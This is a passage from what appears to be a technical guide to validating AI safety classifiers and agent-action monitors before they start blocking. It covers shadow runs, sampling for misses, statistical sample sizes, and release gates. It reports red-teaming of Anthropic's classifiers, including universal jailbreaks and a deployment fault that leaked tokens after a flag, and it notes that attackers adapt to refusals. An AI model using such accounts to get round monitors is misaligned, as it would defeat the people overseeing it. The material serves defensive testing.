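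The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper and reports an 87% drop. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%.

The two baselines come from different classifiers and different measurements. For the 0.38%, researchers ran the chemical-weapons version on 5,000 conversations and found 19 more refusals than with the unguarded model. Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The 0.073% is the share of live queries that a later version of the same design, covering more kinds of weapon, refused in its first week in production.

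The units also differ, since the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each conversation had five queries and flags occurred independently, a rate of 0.05% per query would be about 0.25% per conversation. Real flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would narrow the gap between the per-query and per-conversation rates, but some of the 87% reduction may still come from the change of unit.

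The 0.073% is the fairer baseline because it comes from a classifier with similar coverage, measured on live traffic. By the same measure, the new system flagged slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage over them was lower cost.

### Whether the new system was blocking

The paper doesn't make clear whether Constitutional Classifiers++ had started to block answers. Cunningham and colleagues call the December test a shadow deployment, but they also write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5". The announcement refers to a month of "deployment". Neither gives a date for a switch to enforcement. Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 confirms that the company's classifiers block answers in real time and that it has changed them repeatedly, but the report's description of them doesn't name this version. The new system may well have been blocking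 by then, but these documents don't establish it.

*Activating ASL3 protections* describes the first-generation Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic began using in May 2025 to block in real time. The December run therefore tested a replacement for an enforcing classifier, a less risky change than starting to block for the first time.

An older classifier that is already blocking on the same traffic can distort a shadow run. It would cut off some harmful conversations before the new classifier could score them in full, and some attackers may have given up months before the run began. The new classifier's flag rate would then be lower than on unprotected traffic.

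### Sampling and labeling

When an older system is already running, the operator can run the new classifier beside it and start by reviewing the items on which the two disagree. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes such a shadow run for Nous, a safety gate that checks an AI agent's actions with a mix of fixed rules and a language model. Nous ran beside a rule-based system for at least 11 days and scored 30,204 calls, and the two systems agreed on 99.47% of them. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older system had let through, which the researchers count as correct detections, and wrongly flagged 4 more. The researchers then made Nous the primary system and saw no regressions.

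This evidence for the promotion is weaker than it looks, because the developer reviewed only a sample of the 157 and could see Nous's verdict on each case. Many cases were ambiguous, such as an agent reading something and then sending it to an address that might or might not be authorized, and knowing that the system had flagged a case may have made the developer more likely to see harm in it. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge the risk of bias and say that readers shouldn't treat the results as a controlled study. If all 157 were correct, about 97.5% of the extra flags were right, but the figure would fall to about 49% if independent reviewers upheld only half of the 157.

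Reviewing disagreements also can't uncover harmful calls that both systems let through. The 157 and the 4 account for essentially all the disagreements, and the researchers report no review of the other 30,000 or so calls. Their benchmark results suggest that those calls could include some misses. On AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents, Nous stopped 4 of 27, while a general-purpose language model with a simple prompt caught 16.

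To find misses, the operator has to sample items that the classifier didn't flag. A purely random sample is inefficient because harmful items are rare. The operator can instead sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. The table applies this method to the earlier example of 10,000 requests.

| Group | Items | Labeled | Harmful among those labeled | Estimated harmful in group |
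|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 278 | 278 | 80 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 722 | 361 | 8 | 16 |
| Well below the threshold | 9,000 | 2,250 | 1 | 4 |

The labelers read half of the second group, so each harmful item they find there stands for two. They read a quarter of the third group, so each harmful item there stands for four. With this scaling, the estimate is 20 misses among 100 harmful requests, a miss rate of 20%. Without it, the count would be 9 misses and 80 catches, a miss rate of about 10%. The third group's estimate rests on a single item, so it could easily be far off. The next section covers how large such samples need to be.

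The labelers should get the items in random order, without the classifier's scores or verdicts. They should use a definition of harm written before the run, because otherwise they may stretch it to fit what they find. Two people should label each item separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them should have worked on the classifier. The operator should record how often the first two disagree. If trained people judge the same items differently, the measured error rates will depend partly on who did the labeling.

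A language model can label far more items than people can, but it also makes mistakes. In a public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. A similar error rate could greatly inflate an estimate of misses. If a grader wrongly marked 0.26% of harmless queries as harmful, a million queries would produce about 2,600 false misses, over five times the number of flags in Anthropic's shadow run. People should therefore check every apparent miss the model finds, along with a random sample of the items it labels harmless.

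### Lessons from silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals use a similar design, called a silent trial, to test models that predict conditions such as sepsis. The model scores real patients as they are treated, but the clinicians don't see the scores. The comparison suggests several precautions for safety classifiers.

Replayed data can give a model information it wouldn't have had when it needed to decide. Stored hospital records, for example, can include lab results that arrived after the moment of prediction, so a model may do better in a replay than it would at the bedside. Similarly, a replay may give a safety classifier a finished conversation, when in enforcing use it would have to decide partway through. The replay should feed in each conversation piece by piece, and the shadow run should record when each verdict arrives. If the classifier is monitoring an agent, a correct verdict that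 arrives after the agent has deleted a file should count as too late.

Hiding the scores matters because clinicians who see a warning may treat the patient and prevent the illness, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. A safety team could create the same problem by suspending accounts because of shadow flags, which would stop some of the behavior the run is supposed to measure. So the people who handle accounts shouldn't normally see the shadow verdicts. The operator may want an exception for emergencies, but it should then log every intervention and analyze those cases separately.

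Hospitals can also often check a prediction against a later diagnosis. Safety teams rarely learn what a user did with an answer, so they rely more on labels. Agents are easier to check because the operator can look up whether a file disappeared or an email reached an outsider.

Finally, the team should decide the length of the run and the main measures before it starts, so that nobody can end it early because the results look good. One shadow run from October 2026, described in the section on the release gate, had a pre-registered plan of this kind.

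### Red-teaming the release version

A sample of ordinary traffic may contain no skilled attacks. Red-teaming supplies them, and it should run with blocking switched on so that testers can see what the system refuses and try again.

For Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic paid outside testers to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report that the testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight questions.

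That was the lowest rate of the four systems, but one discovery is too few to show that the new system is harder to break than the cascade before it. The testers would have found one or two at the cascade's rate and about four at the oldest design's rate, so the evidence of improvement over the oldest design is somewhat stronger. Anthropic had also raised the top reward and given testers practice questions by then, which probably made them more effective.

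Paid testers can also miss attacks that others find. In the bounty program for the cascade, no tester found a single jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The length of the test also matters, because a short test can miss attacks that take longer to develop. In the February 2025 public test, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

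Results for one version of a classifier may not hold for the next. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that the company's large-scale red-teaming covered earlier classifiers. The production classifiers were smaller and designed for a lower false-positive rate, so they might be easier to break. Anthropic also had its own staff and outside partners test release candidates. By February 2026, it generally ran a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers.

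The release version includes the software around the classifier. During the red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment fault that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A replay or a shadow run couldn't have revealed this fault, because neither blocks anything.

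Testing also can't reveal errors on traffic that never reaches the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An operator can look for such gaps during a shadow run by comparing the number of verdicts with the number of requests on every route to the model. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own platform, AWS and Google's cloud to check that all three block the same content. This works well only for routes the operator knows to test.

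### What a shadow run cannot record

A shadow run doesn't block anyone, so its data can't include users' reactions to being blocked, such as rephrasing a question, complaining or changing tactics. A larger sample doesn't help, because these reactions begin only when the classifier starts to enforce.

Enforcement could raise or lower the flag rate seen in a shadow run. Someone who is refused an answer to a harmless question may try three other wordings, which could add three more flags. But during a shadow run the model answers flagged requests, so the conversation may continue on the same subject and trigger further flags that blocking the first request might have prevented. The operator should record the first flag in each conversation separately from the total, because first flags better indicate how many people would run into a block.

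Complaints are useful evidence of false alarms, but a shadow run produces none. Their absence doesn't show that users are happy with the classifier's decisions.

The miss rate will probably rise after the switch to enforcement, at least among determined attackers. During a shadow run, the people sending harmful requests have had no reason to avoid this classifier. Once it starts blocking requests, attackers and agents can learn from each refusal, as in the earlier split-token case.

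Red-teaming with blocking on captures some of this adaptation by attackers, but it shows little about how ordinary users react, since a paid tester won't cancel a subscription over a wrong refusal. The operator can ask employees to do their normal work with blocking on and record what they do after each refusal. Employees are more patient than customers, though, and know whom to ask when something breaks. The operator eventually has to block some customer requests to learn how customers react.

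## How much evidence is enough

A shadow run or replay gives an operator counts, such as 3 false flags in 15,000 requests. The operator then has to decide whether those counts rule out an error rate high enough to make blocking a mistake. The calculations below use an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. Its classifier has a recall of 90%.

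### Precision when harm is rare

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests each day. The number of false flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 90 | 0.18% |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.005% | about 50 | 90 | 64% |

If r is the recall, b the base rate and f the false-positive rate, then

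precision = rb / (rb + f(1−b))

When harm is rare, 1−b is close to 1, so precision depends mainly on how rb compares with the false-positive rate, f. Here rb is 0.009%, and a false-positive rate of 0.5% is more than 50 times larger. Better recall improves precision only slightly. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, its precision at a false-positive rate of 0.05% would rise from 15% to 17%.

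The cost rule shows how low the false-positive rate has to be. With the earlier values of H = 5,000 and a = 0.6, a harmful request that goes through costs 2,000 after review, so blocking 90 of them a day saves 180,000. The operator then breaks even at 3,600 false blocks a day (a false-positive rate of 0.36%) if each costs 50, or at 500 a day (0.05%) if each costs 360. The rest of this section uses 0.05% as the target.

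A very small increase in the false-positive rate can greatly reduce precision. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000. A test with no false positives in 13,000 appears to have a precision of 100%, but one false positive in 13,000 lowers that to 4.9%. Also lowering the test's recall from 100% to 90% reduces precision only slightly further, to 4.5%.

Precision measured at one base rate also doesn't carry over to another. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehavior by language models, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if its miss rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. A monitor exactly at both limits has a false-positive rate of about 2.8%, and its precision on the invented service would be about 0.27%. Interpreting a vendor's precision figure therefore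 requires knowing the share of harmful items in the vendor's test.

### How many harmless requests to test

Suppose the operator tests n harmless requests and the classifier flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate is f and the requests are independent, the chance of that result is (1−f)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1−f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1−f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

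For small f, ln(1−f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

If a classifier raises no false flags in n harmless requests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. To support a false-positive rate below 0.05%, the operator needs 3/0.0005, or about 6,000, harmless requests without a false flag. For a rate below 0.5%, 600 are enough.

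The 95% means that a classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would pass the 6,000-request test by luck about one time in 20. But many good classifiers would fail the test. One with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the target, has a 45% chance of at least one false flag in 6,000 requests. The operator can avoid this by testing more requests and allowing a few errors.

| False flags allowed | Harmless requests needed to support a rate below 0.05% | Chance that a classifier with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
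|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 3 | 15,600 | 93% |
| 5 | 21,100 | 98% |

The larger tests take little time or labeling on live traffic. The invented service receives 21,100 requests in about half an hour. Only about two of them are harmful, so the total can stand in for the number of harmless requests, and labelers only have to read the requests that were flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, that is about a dozen.

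### How many harmful examples to test

Recall is harder to test because the service receives only 100 harmful requests a day and the operator doesn't know which ones they are. Most operators will need examples from red-teaming or past incidents.

The aerospace industry faces a similar problem when it tests inspectors who look for cracks in hardware. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains the usual test, in which an inspector examines 29 cracks of a given size. Finding all 29 supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because an inspector who finds only 90% of cracks would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding all 29. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

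The same calculation gives the number of harmful examples an operator needs to support a recall of at least 90%.

| Misses allowed | Harmful examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 5 | 103 |

A classifier with a true recall of 95% has a 23% chance of passing the 29-example test, but a 59% chance of passing a 103-example test that allows up to five misses. Higher targets need many more examples, such as 299 with no misses to support a recall of 99%. OpenAI's replay of 309 unsafe conversations, with four misses, supports a recall of at least about 97% if the conversations were independent.

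The operator should fix the number of examples before the test. In the procedure that ASTM describes, an inspector who misses one crack in 29 may get 17 more and pass by finding all of those, for a total of 45 in 46. A single test of 46 cracks that allowed one miss would meet the 95% standard. But the procedure gives two chances to pass, so an inspector who finds only 90% of cracks passes about 7.2% of the time, more than the 5% the standard allows. An operator who keeps adding examples until the classifier passes will further increase the chance of passing an inadequate one.

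A recall test needs a false-positive test beside it, because a classifier that flags everything would catch 29 out of 29. In *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability*, Generazio of NASA also calculates an upper limit for false calls, and warns that an inspection system can reach its detection target by making more false calls.

### Parallax: no false blocks in 50 actions

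*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tests a system that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. The system applies fixed rules first, then a pattern matcher and a small trained classifier, then a language model, and in a few cases it asks a person. In its default configuration, it blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software packages and sending email. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it blocks legitimate actions is still about 6% (3/50).

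Fokou reports a false-positive rate of 0%, based on 50 actions with no false blocks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 6%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 50 actions without a false block 78% of the time. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 independent actions per job would have at least one false block in 39% of its jobs.

With the strictest settings, Parallax blocked 18 of the same 50 actions. The trained classifier, which the default configuration skips for seven types of action, blocked 14 of them. The language model blocked the other four, and it handles those commands the same way in both configurations. Fokou attributes these four blocks to variation between runs and notes that they may or may not recur. So another run of the default configuration could plausibly have blocked four of the 50, or 8%. Repeating the 50 actions would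 show how much the verdicts vary, but enlarging the sample would require new actions.

The attack results have a different weakness. In the default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) after testing revealed gaps and Fokou added rules for credential files and system paths, along with 17 patterns for dangerous commands. This is a sensible way to improve a security policy, but if the same attacks exposed the gaps and produced the final score, the score partly measures how well the new rules fit those attacks. The operator would then need fresh attacks to estimate the miss rate.

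### Finding the misses

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical service flags 590 requests a day and leaves 999,410 unflagged. Ten of the unflagged requests are harmful, about 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain 0.1 harmful requests on average, so labelers would find no harmful requests in nine out of ten such samples.

Finding no harmful requests in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones is weak evidence of high recall. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged requests could still be harmful, or about 300 a day. The classifier catches 90 a day, so its recall could be as low as 23%. If it misses one harmful request per 100,000 requests, labelers would have to read 300,000 random requests to find three misses on average. At 30 seconds each, that would take 2,500 hours.

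The operator can do better with the uneven sampling described in the previous section, which concentrates on the score bands nearest the threshold. In this invented example, the labelers again read 10,000 requests.

| Score band | Requests | Actual misses | Labeled | Misses found | Requests each label represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
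| Middle | 15,000 | 3 | 5,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 983,410 | 1 | 4,000 | 0 | about 246 | 0 |

The labelers find seven misses where a random sample would probably have found none, and the estimate of nine is close to the true ten. But even if they find no harmful requests among 4,000 from the low band, that band could still contain about 740, far more than the other two together. The estimate is good only if the classifier gives most harmful requests at least a middling score, and an attack that fools it completely could score very low. The operator can search the low band with a detector that works differently, and can also test recall directly on the harmful examples described above.

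Social media companies use this kind of sampling to estimate how often people see posts that break the rules. For its *prevalence metric*, Meta says it samples more heavily where certain types of violation are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples posts every day according to their views and a model's risk score. A small constant in the formula gives even low-scoring posts some chance of selection. Pinterest then divides each result by the post's probability of selection to correct for the uneven sampling.

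Uneven sampling reduces the effective sample size, which Dobi and colleagues track by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, the 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 4,100, because the 4,000 low-band labels account for nearly all the total weight. The drop is worth accepting here because the labelers find many more misses, but if the operator moved most of the remaining low-band labels elsewhere, a single miss found in that band could dominate the estimate.

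Tests on other classifiers suggest that the savings vary widely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a method that divides items into groups and favors those with more suspicious scores within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, meaning that its average squared error was about a ninth as large. With 500 labels on credit defaults, it was only 1.4 times as efficient. Using scores without groups did slightly worse than random sampling on a small breast cancer dataset, where the scores predicted the errors poorly. The rarest errors in these tests affected 0.44% of items, hundreds of times the share of misses in the invented service, so the gains may not carry over.

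### When a sample is smaller than it looks

The rule of three and the 29-example test both assume independent trials. Suppose the operator's 6,000 harmless requests come from only 300 people, with 20 requests each. If the classifier tends to treat all of one person's requests alike, each person's later requests add little information. Statisticians approximate the effective sample size by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results are for the same person. With ρ at 0.5, the 6,000 requests provide about as much information as 570 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.05% to about 0.5%. Taking one request from each of 6,000 people avoids the problem.

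Repeated trials of one scenario are equally misleading. If a classifier flags the same malware request 29 times out of 29, the result supports a high recall for that request but doesn't show that the classifier would catch 29 different ones. ASTM requires 29 independent opportunities to detect defects of the same type and size, because detection rates differ between types.

A safety classifier's recall can vary widely with the type of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content-safety classifier from Meta. The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the attacks on agents in AgentDojo, and it falsely blocked about 9% and 10% of harmless items, respectively. A test made up mostly of the first type would show high average recall despite the weakness on the second. The operator should therefore set a separate recall requirement, with its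 own test examples, for each type of harm that matters.

A sample can also mislead if the team tunes the classifier on the test data, which freezing the version is meant to prevent. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 6,000 harmless requests, and every version has a true false-positive rate of 0.05%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, meaning that it flags none of the requests. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64%. Versions of one classifier make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 5%. The team should choose the threshold on one set of requests and run the final test once on another.

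### Labeling errors

Like the automated grader described earlier, human labelers can report far more false misses than real ones. Suppose they wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful. In a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests from the invented service, they would report about 10 misses, although such a sample contains only 0.1 real misses on average. Scaled up to the full day, that gives an estimate of 1,000 misses and a recall of about 8%. The score-band method has the same problem, because one wrong label in the low band adds 246 misses to the estimate.

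At Pinterest, where a language model does the labeling, Dobi and colleagues can correct for such mistakes with a formula. If m is the measured share of harmful items, f is the labeler's false-positive rate and r is its recall, then

true share = (m − f) / (r − f)

With a true share of 0.1%, an f of 0.1% and an r of 90%, the labeler reports 0.19%, about half of which is false positives, and the formula corrects this to 0.1%. The correction works only if the operator knows f precisely. If the operator entered 0.1% but f were really 0.15%, the result would be about 0.16%, more than half too high. For the invented service, f would have to be far below the 1-in-100,000 share of misses, and supporting even an f of 1 in 100,000 would require the labeler to label 300,000 harmless items without an error.

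Rechecking the apparent misses, as recommended earlier, takes much less work. When Pinterest's figures move unexpectedly, the team relabels the same posts and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to policy experts. The experts typically find that the labeler's false positives are borderline posts. Operators can expect similar disputes about safety classifiers, so their written definition of harm should cover borderline requests.

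### Activation probes on legitimate same-topic requests

Even a large, accurately labeled sample can give the wrong answer if it contains the wrong kind of harmless requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) demonstrates this with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Schwarz built probes for five open-weight models by comparing their activations on 100 harmful requests with those on 100 ordinary instructions. He then used another 100 harmful requests to set each probe's threshold, which was meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

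Schwarz then tested the probes on two sets of harmless requests without changing the thresholds. One was XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 harmless prompts meant to be hard for safety systems. The other came from Twin-70, a set of 70 pairs of requests on the same topic with similar wording. In each pair, one request asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one asks for help deploying malware and the other for help analyzing it after an attack.

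| Model | Harmless XSTest requests blocked, of 250 | Harmless Twin-70 requests blocked, of 70 | Harmful Twin-70 requests caught, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 69 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 57 | 66 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 48 | 66 |

The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 1.2% on XSTest and from 69% to 99% on the matched requests. Sample size can't explain the gap. Even for the Qwen 32B model, which had the smallest gap, the 95% intervals run from 0% to 1.5% on XSTest and from 56% to 79% on Twin-70. An operator who tested only on XSTest would not have seen the high false-positive rate on the matched requests.

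The probes had probably learned to detect dangerous subjects more than harmful intentions. Simple classifiers that used only words or letter sequences also separated the broad harmful and harmless data well, but did little better than chance on the matched pairs. Even after Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the miss rate and false-positive rate on the remaining pairs still averaged 23% to 33%. Other types of probe trained on the same data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

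Probes trained on matched pairs did much better, with an average error of 4% to 11% on held-out pairs. The activations therefore contained useful information about the difference, but the probes trained on the original data hadn't learned to use it.

Language models drafted the pairs, Schwarz selected and labeled them, and they are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate false-positive rates on real traffic. Labeling mistakes are unlikely to explain the result, since a separate AI judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels and removing the disputed pairs changed the rates only slightly. The judge rated the two requests as similar in wording and form in only 72% of pairs. The study also tests probes on their own, while Anthropic's system sends a probe's flags to a second classifier that can clear them.

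### Which harmless traffic to include

The test needs a random sample of the operator's own harmless traffic, because only that gives the false-positive rate for the whole service. It also needs a separate sample of legitimate requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. For a cyberattack classifier, these could come from security analysts, teachers and people responding to a network break-in. A chemistry classifier needs questions from chemists and toxicologists.

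An overall rate can hide what happens to these users, as with the chemists mentioned earlier. Suppose 1,000 of the invented service's daily requests are legitimate work on dangerous subjects, and the classifier flags 70% of them but only 0.05% of other harmless requests. The overall false-positive rate would be 0.12%, and precision would fall from 15% to about 7%. A random sample of 6,000 requests would contain only about six from this group. The operator would probably see that the overall rate was too high, but could easily miss that one group was getting most of its requests refused.

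The same-topic sample can be much smaller than 6,000 if the operator sets a looser limit on the false-flag rate for that group. If 300 requests from different people produce no false flags, the group's rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 requests, the upper bound is about 10%. If the operator includes the group in an overall estimate, it should weight the result by the group's real share of traffic.

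Both samples should have the same form as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Fokou attributes the 14 false blocks by Parallax's trained classifier to a mismatch of this kind, because the classifier was trained on text written to attack language models and then used on file contents, emails and web requests. The test for a coding agent's classifier should include harmless agent actions, including legitimate deletions and changes to credentials, and the test for a chatbot's classifier should include long conversations as well as single questions. If the service operates in several languages, the test should cover them too, unlike Schwarz's, which was entirely in English.

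## Writing the release gate and the record of evidence

A release gate sets the conditions for enforcement before the operator reads the test results. An operator who sets them afterwards can nearly always find a reason to accept the results. If a team hoped for a false-positive rate of about 0.05% and measures 0.07%, someone will point out that several of the false flags were borderline or that the week was unusual, and may be right. The gate record contains the conditions, the evidence, the decision and who made it, so that someone who wasn't involved can check whether the classifier met the conditions.

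### What to fix before reading the data

The gate should settle the following:

- the exact version of the classifier, its threshold and the model it guards
- the scope, meaning the kinds of harm, groups of users and routes to the model
- the largest acceptable false-positive and miss rates, and how confidently the tests must rule out anything worse
- the length of the shadow run
- the red-teaming standard, including what counts as a successful attack
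- what the operator will compare the classifier with
- the conditions for returning to advisory use
- the person who decides

Error limits work best as counts. A limit of at most 5 false flags in 21,100 harmless requests is less open to dispute than a percentage alone, and meeting it supports a false-positive rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. The gate should also specify how to handle items the labelers disagree on, since reclassifying two or three borderline items can turn a failure into a pass.

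Besides preventing an early stop, a fixed length for the shadow run keeps a team from extending a bad run until the average improves.

The comparison with current practice is easy to leave out. If nothing checks requests today, the classifier only has to prevent more harm than it causes. If it replaces a person who approves each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode (described later), the operator also needs to know how many harmful actions that person lets through.

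The guarded model may also refuse some harmful requests on its own. If it refuses 95 of 100 without the classifier, and the two together stop 97, the classifier has added only two. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish tests both with and without their safeguards. One reason is that a model can look safe only because it doesn't know enough to do harm. For a release gate, this means running the harmful examples once with the classifier off.

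The person who decides on release should not manage the team that built the classifier. That person may need to overrule the gate in an emergency, but the record should then show that the classifier failed the gate and explain the exception.

### A completed gate record

The record below is for the invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Its classifier screens for requests for help making toxic agents. The operator signed the conditions on March 2 and read the results on March 20.

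| Item | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Build 14, threshold 0.70, guarding version 3.2 of the assistant; any change restarts the tests | Unchanged |
| Scope | Website and API; ordinary and laboratory accounts pass or fail separately | As planned |
| False positives, ordinary accounts | At most 5 in 21,100 harmless requests, one per account (below 0.05%) | 3, upper limit 0.037%: pass |
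| False positives, laboratory accounts | At most 6 in 400 harmless requests, one per account (below 3%) | 11, upper limit 4.5%: fail |
| Misses | At most 5 in 103 harmful requests that the team had not used before (below 10%) | 4, upper limit 8.7%: pass |
| Shadow run | 14 days; verdicts for 99.9% of requests on each route; flags on all 20 planted harmful requests | 99.97%; 20 of 20: pass |
| Red-teaming | 300 hours with blocking on; no single method answers more than five of eight questions | The best method answered three: pass |
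| Comparison | Lower expected loss than current practice, in which staff read flags the next morning | At most about 18,000 a day in false blocks, against 180,000 in harm prevented: pass |
| Return to advisory use | More than 1,000 blocks in a day, or a planted request gets through; the engineer on call may switch back alone | Switch tested March 19 |
| Decision | Head of operations | Enforce for ordinary accounts from March 24; keep laboratory accounts advisory |

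The comparison uses the earlier values of H = 5,000 and a = 0.6, a cost of 50 per false block, and an estimate of 100 harmful requests a day. The record should state these assumptions so that a reader who disagrees with one can redo the calculation.

The result for the laboratory accounts doesn't pass, though a team might be tempted to accept it. The classifier flagged 11 of 400 requests, or 2.75%, which is under the 3% limit, but a sample of 400 can't rule out a rate of 4.5%. The classifier may still be good enough for chemists, but the team would need a fresh sample to show this. If the true rate is 2.75%, that sample would need nearly 12,000 requests for an even chance of passing. The team would probably do better to improve the classifier.

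The operator should keep the data behind each row, a list of everything it excluded, and any objections from staff. If someone finds a mistake in the gate after the data have been collected, the operator should add a dated amendment and leave the original wording visible.

### A pre-registered move out of shadow

Researchers in medicine and psychology often pre-register a study, committing to their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, did this for a detector in a working system of AI agents. The system writes digests and analyses for its user, and sometimes turns an internal error into plausible text. In one case it received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

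Wu's detector reads the finished texts once a day. It first applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. One of them, for example, looks for error codes. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and has to quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the original.

In shadow mode, the verdicts appeared in a separate part of a daily report. In what Wu calls enforcing mode, they lowered quality scores and triggered alerts to a person. The verdicts blocked nothing in either mode, so both are advisory by the test given earlier. The study is still a useful example of a gate because Wu both built the detector and had to decide when to trust it with more responsibility.

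Wu set three criteria before reading the shadow data:

1. No systematic false positive remained unfixed.
2. The detector had made at least one confirmed correct detection, or had raised no flags at all.
3. A day without flags cost almost nothing in calls to the language model.

In the first production run, on June 29, a rule against repeated filler text produced a false positive on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The error would have recurred every day. Wu changed the rule the same day to ignore short repeated fields, then reran the stored test cases. The registered shadow window opened the next day and ran for 26 days without a verdict.

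On July 24, Wu checked the criteria and decided to switch. The 26th day of the window came later, so the decision was based on at most 25 days.

Preparing for the switch exposed two faults that the quiet window had hidden. The program that launched the detector never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so changing the setting to "on" would have had no effect. The detector's own automated tests had also been adding false failures to the production record, about three a day for roughly two months. Wu fixed both faults before turning on the new mode.

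Even so, the new mode had no effect on its first day, July 26. The software added verdicts to the list after preparing the scoring instructions, so they could not change a score, but the report was labeled as if they had. Wu found the problem in an audit the same day.

Wu planned to analyze 14 days in the new mode but ended up with 12. A rule assigned each day to a mode using a field in the log, and the July 26 entry lacked that field because Wu added it partway through the day. The last day was missing because the computer was off. The detector gave no verdicts in the 12 days, so Wu reported its live precision as undefined rather than 100%. By October 5, another 56 daily runs had passed without a verdict.

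The pre-registration was less strict than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, Wu froze the analysis rules before the new mode began, but a later section gives their date as July 31, several days after the start. Wu would have known by then that the July 26 entry lacked the field. This made little difference, since including that day would only have raised the number of quiet days from 12 to 13, but a gate record should include dates so that readers can catch such discrepancies.

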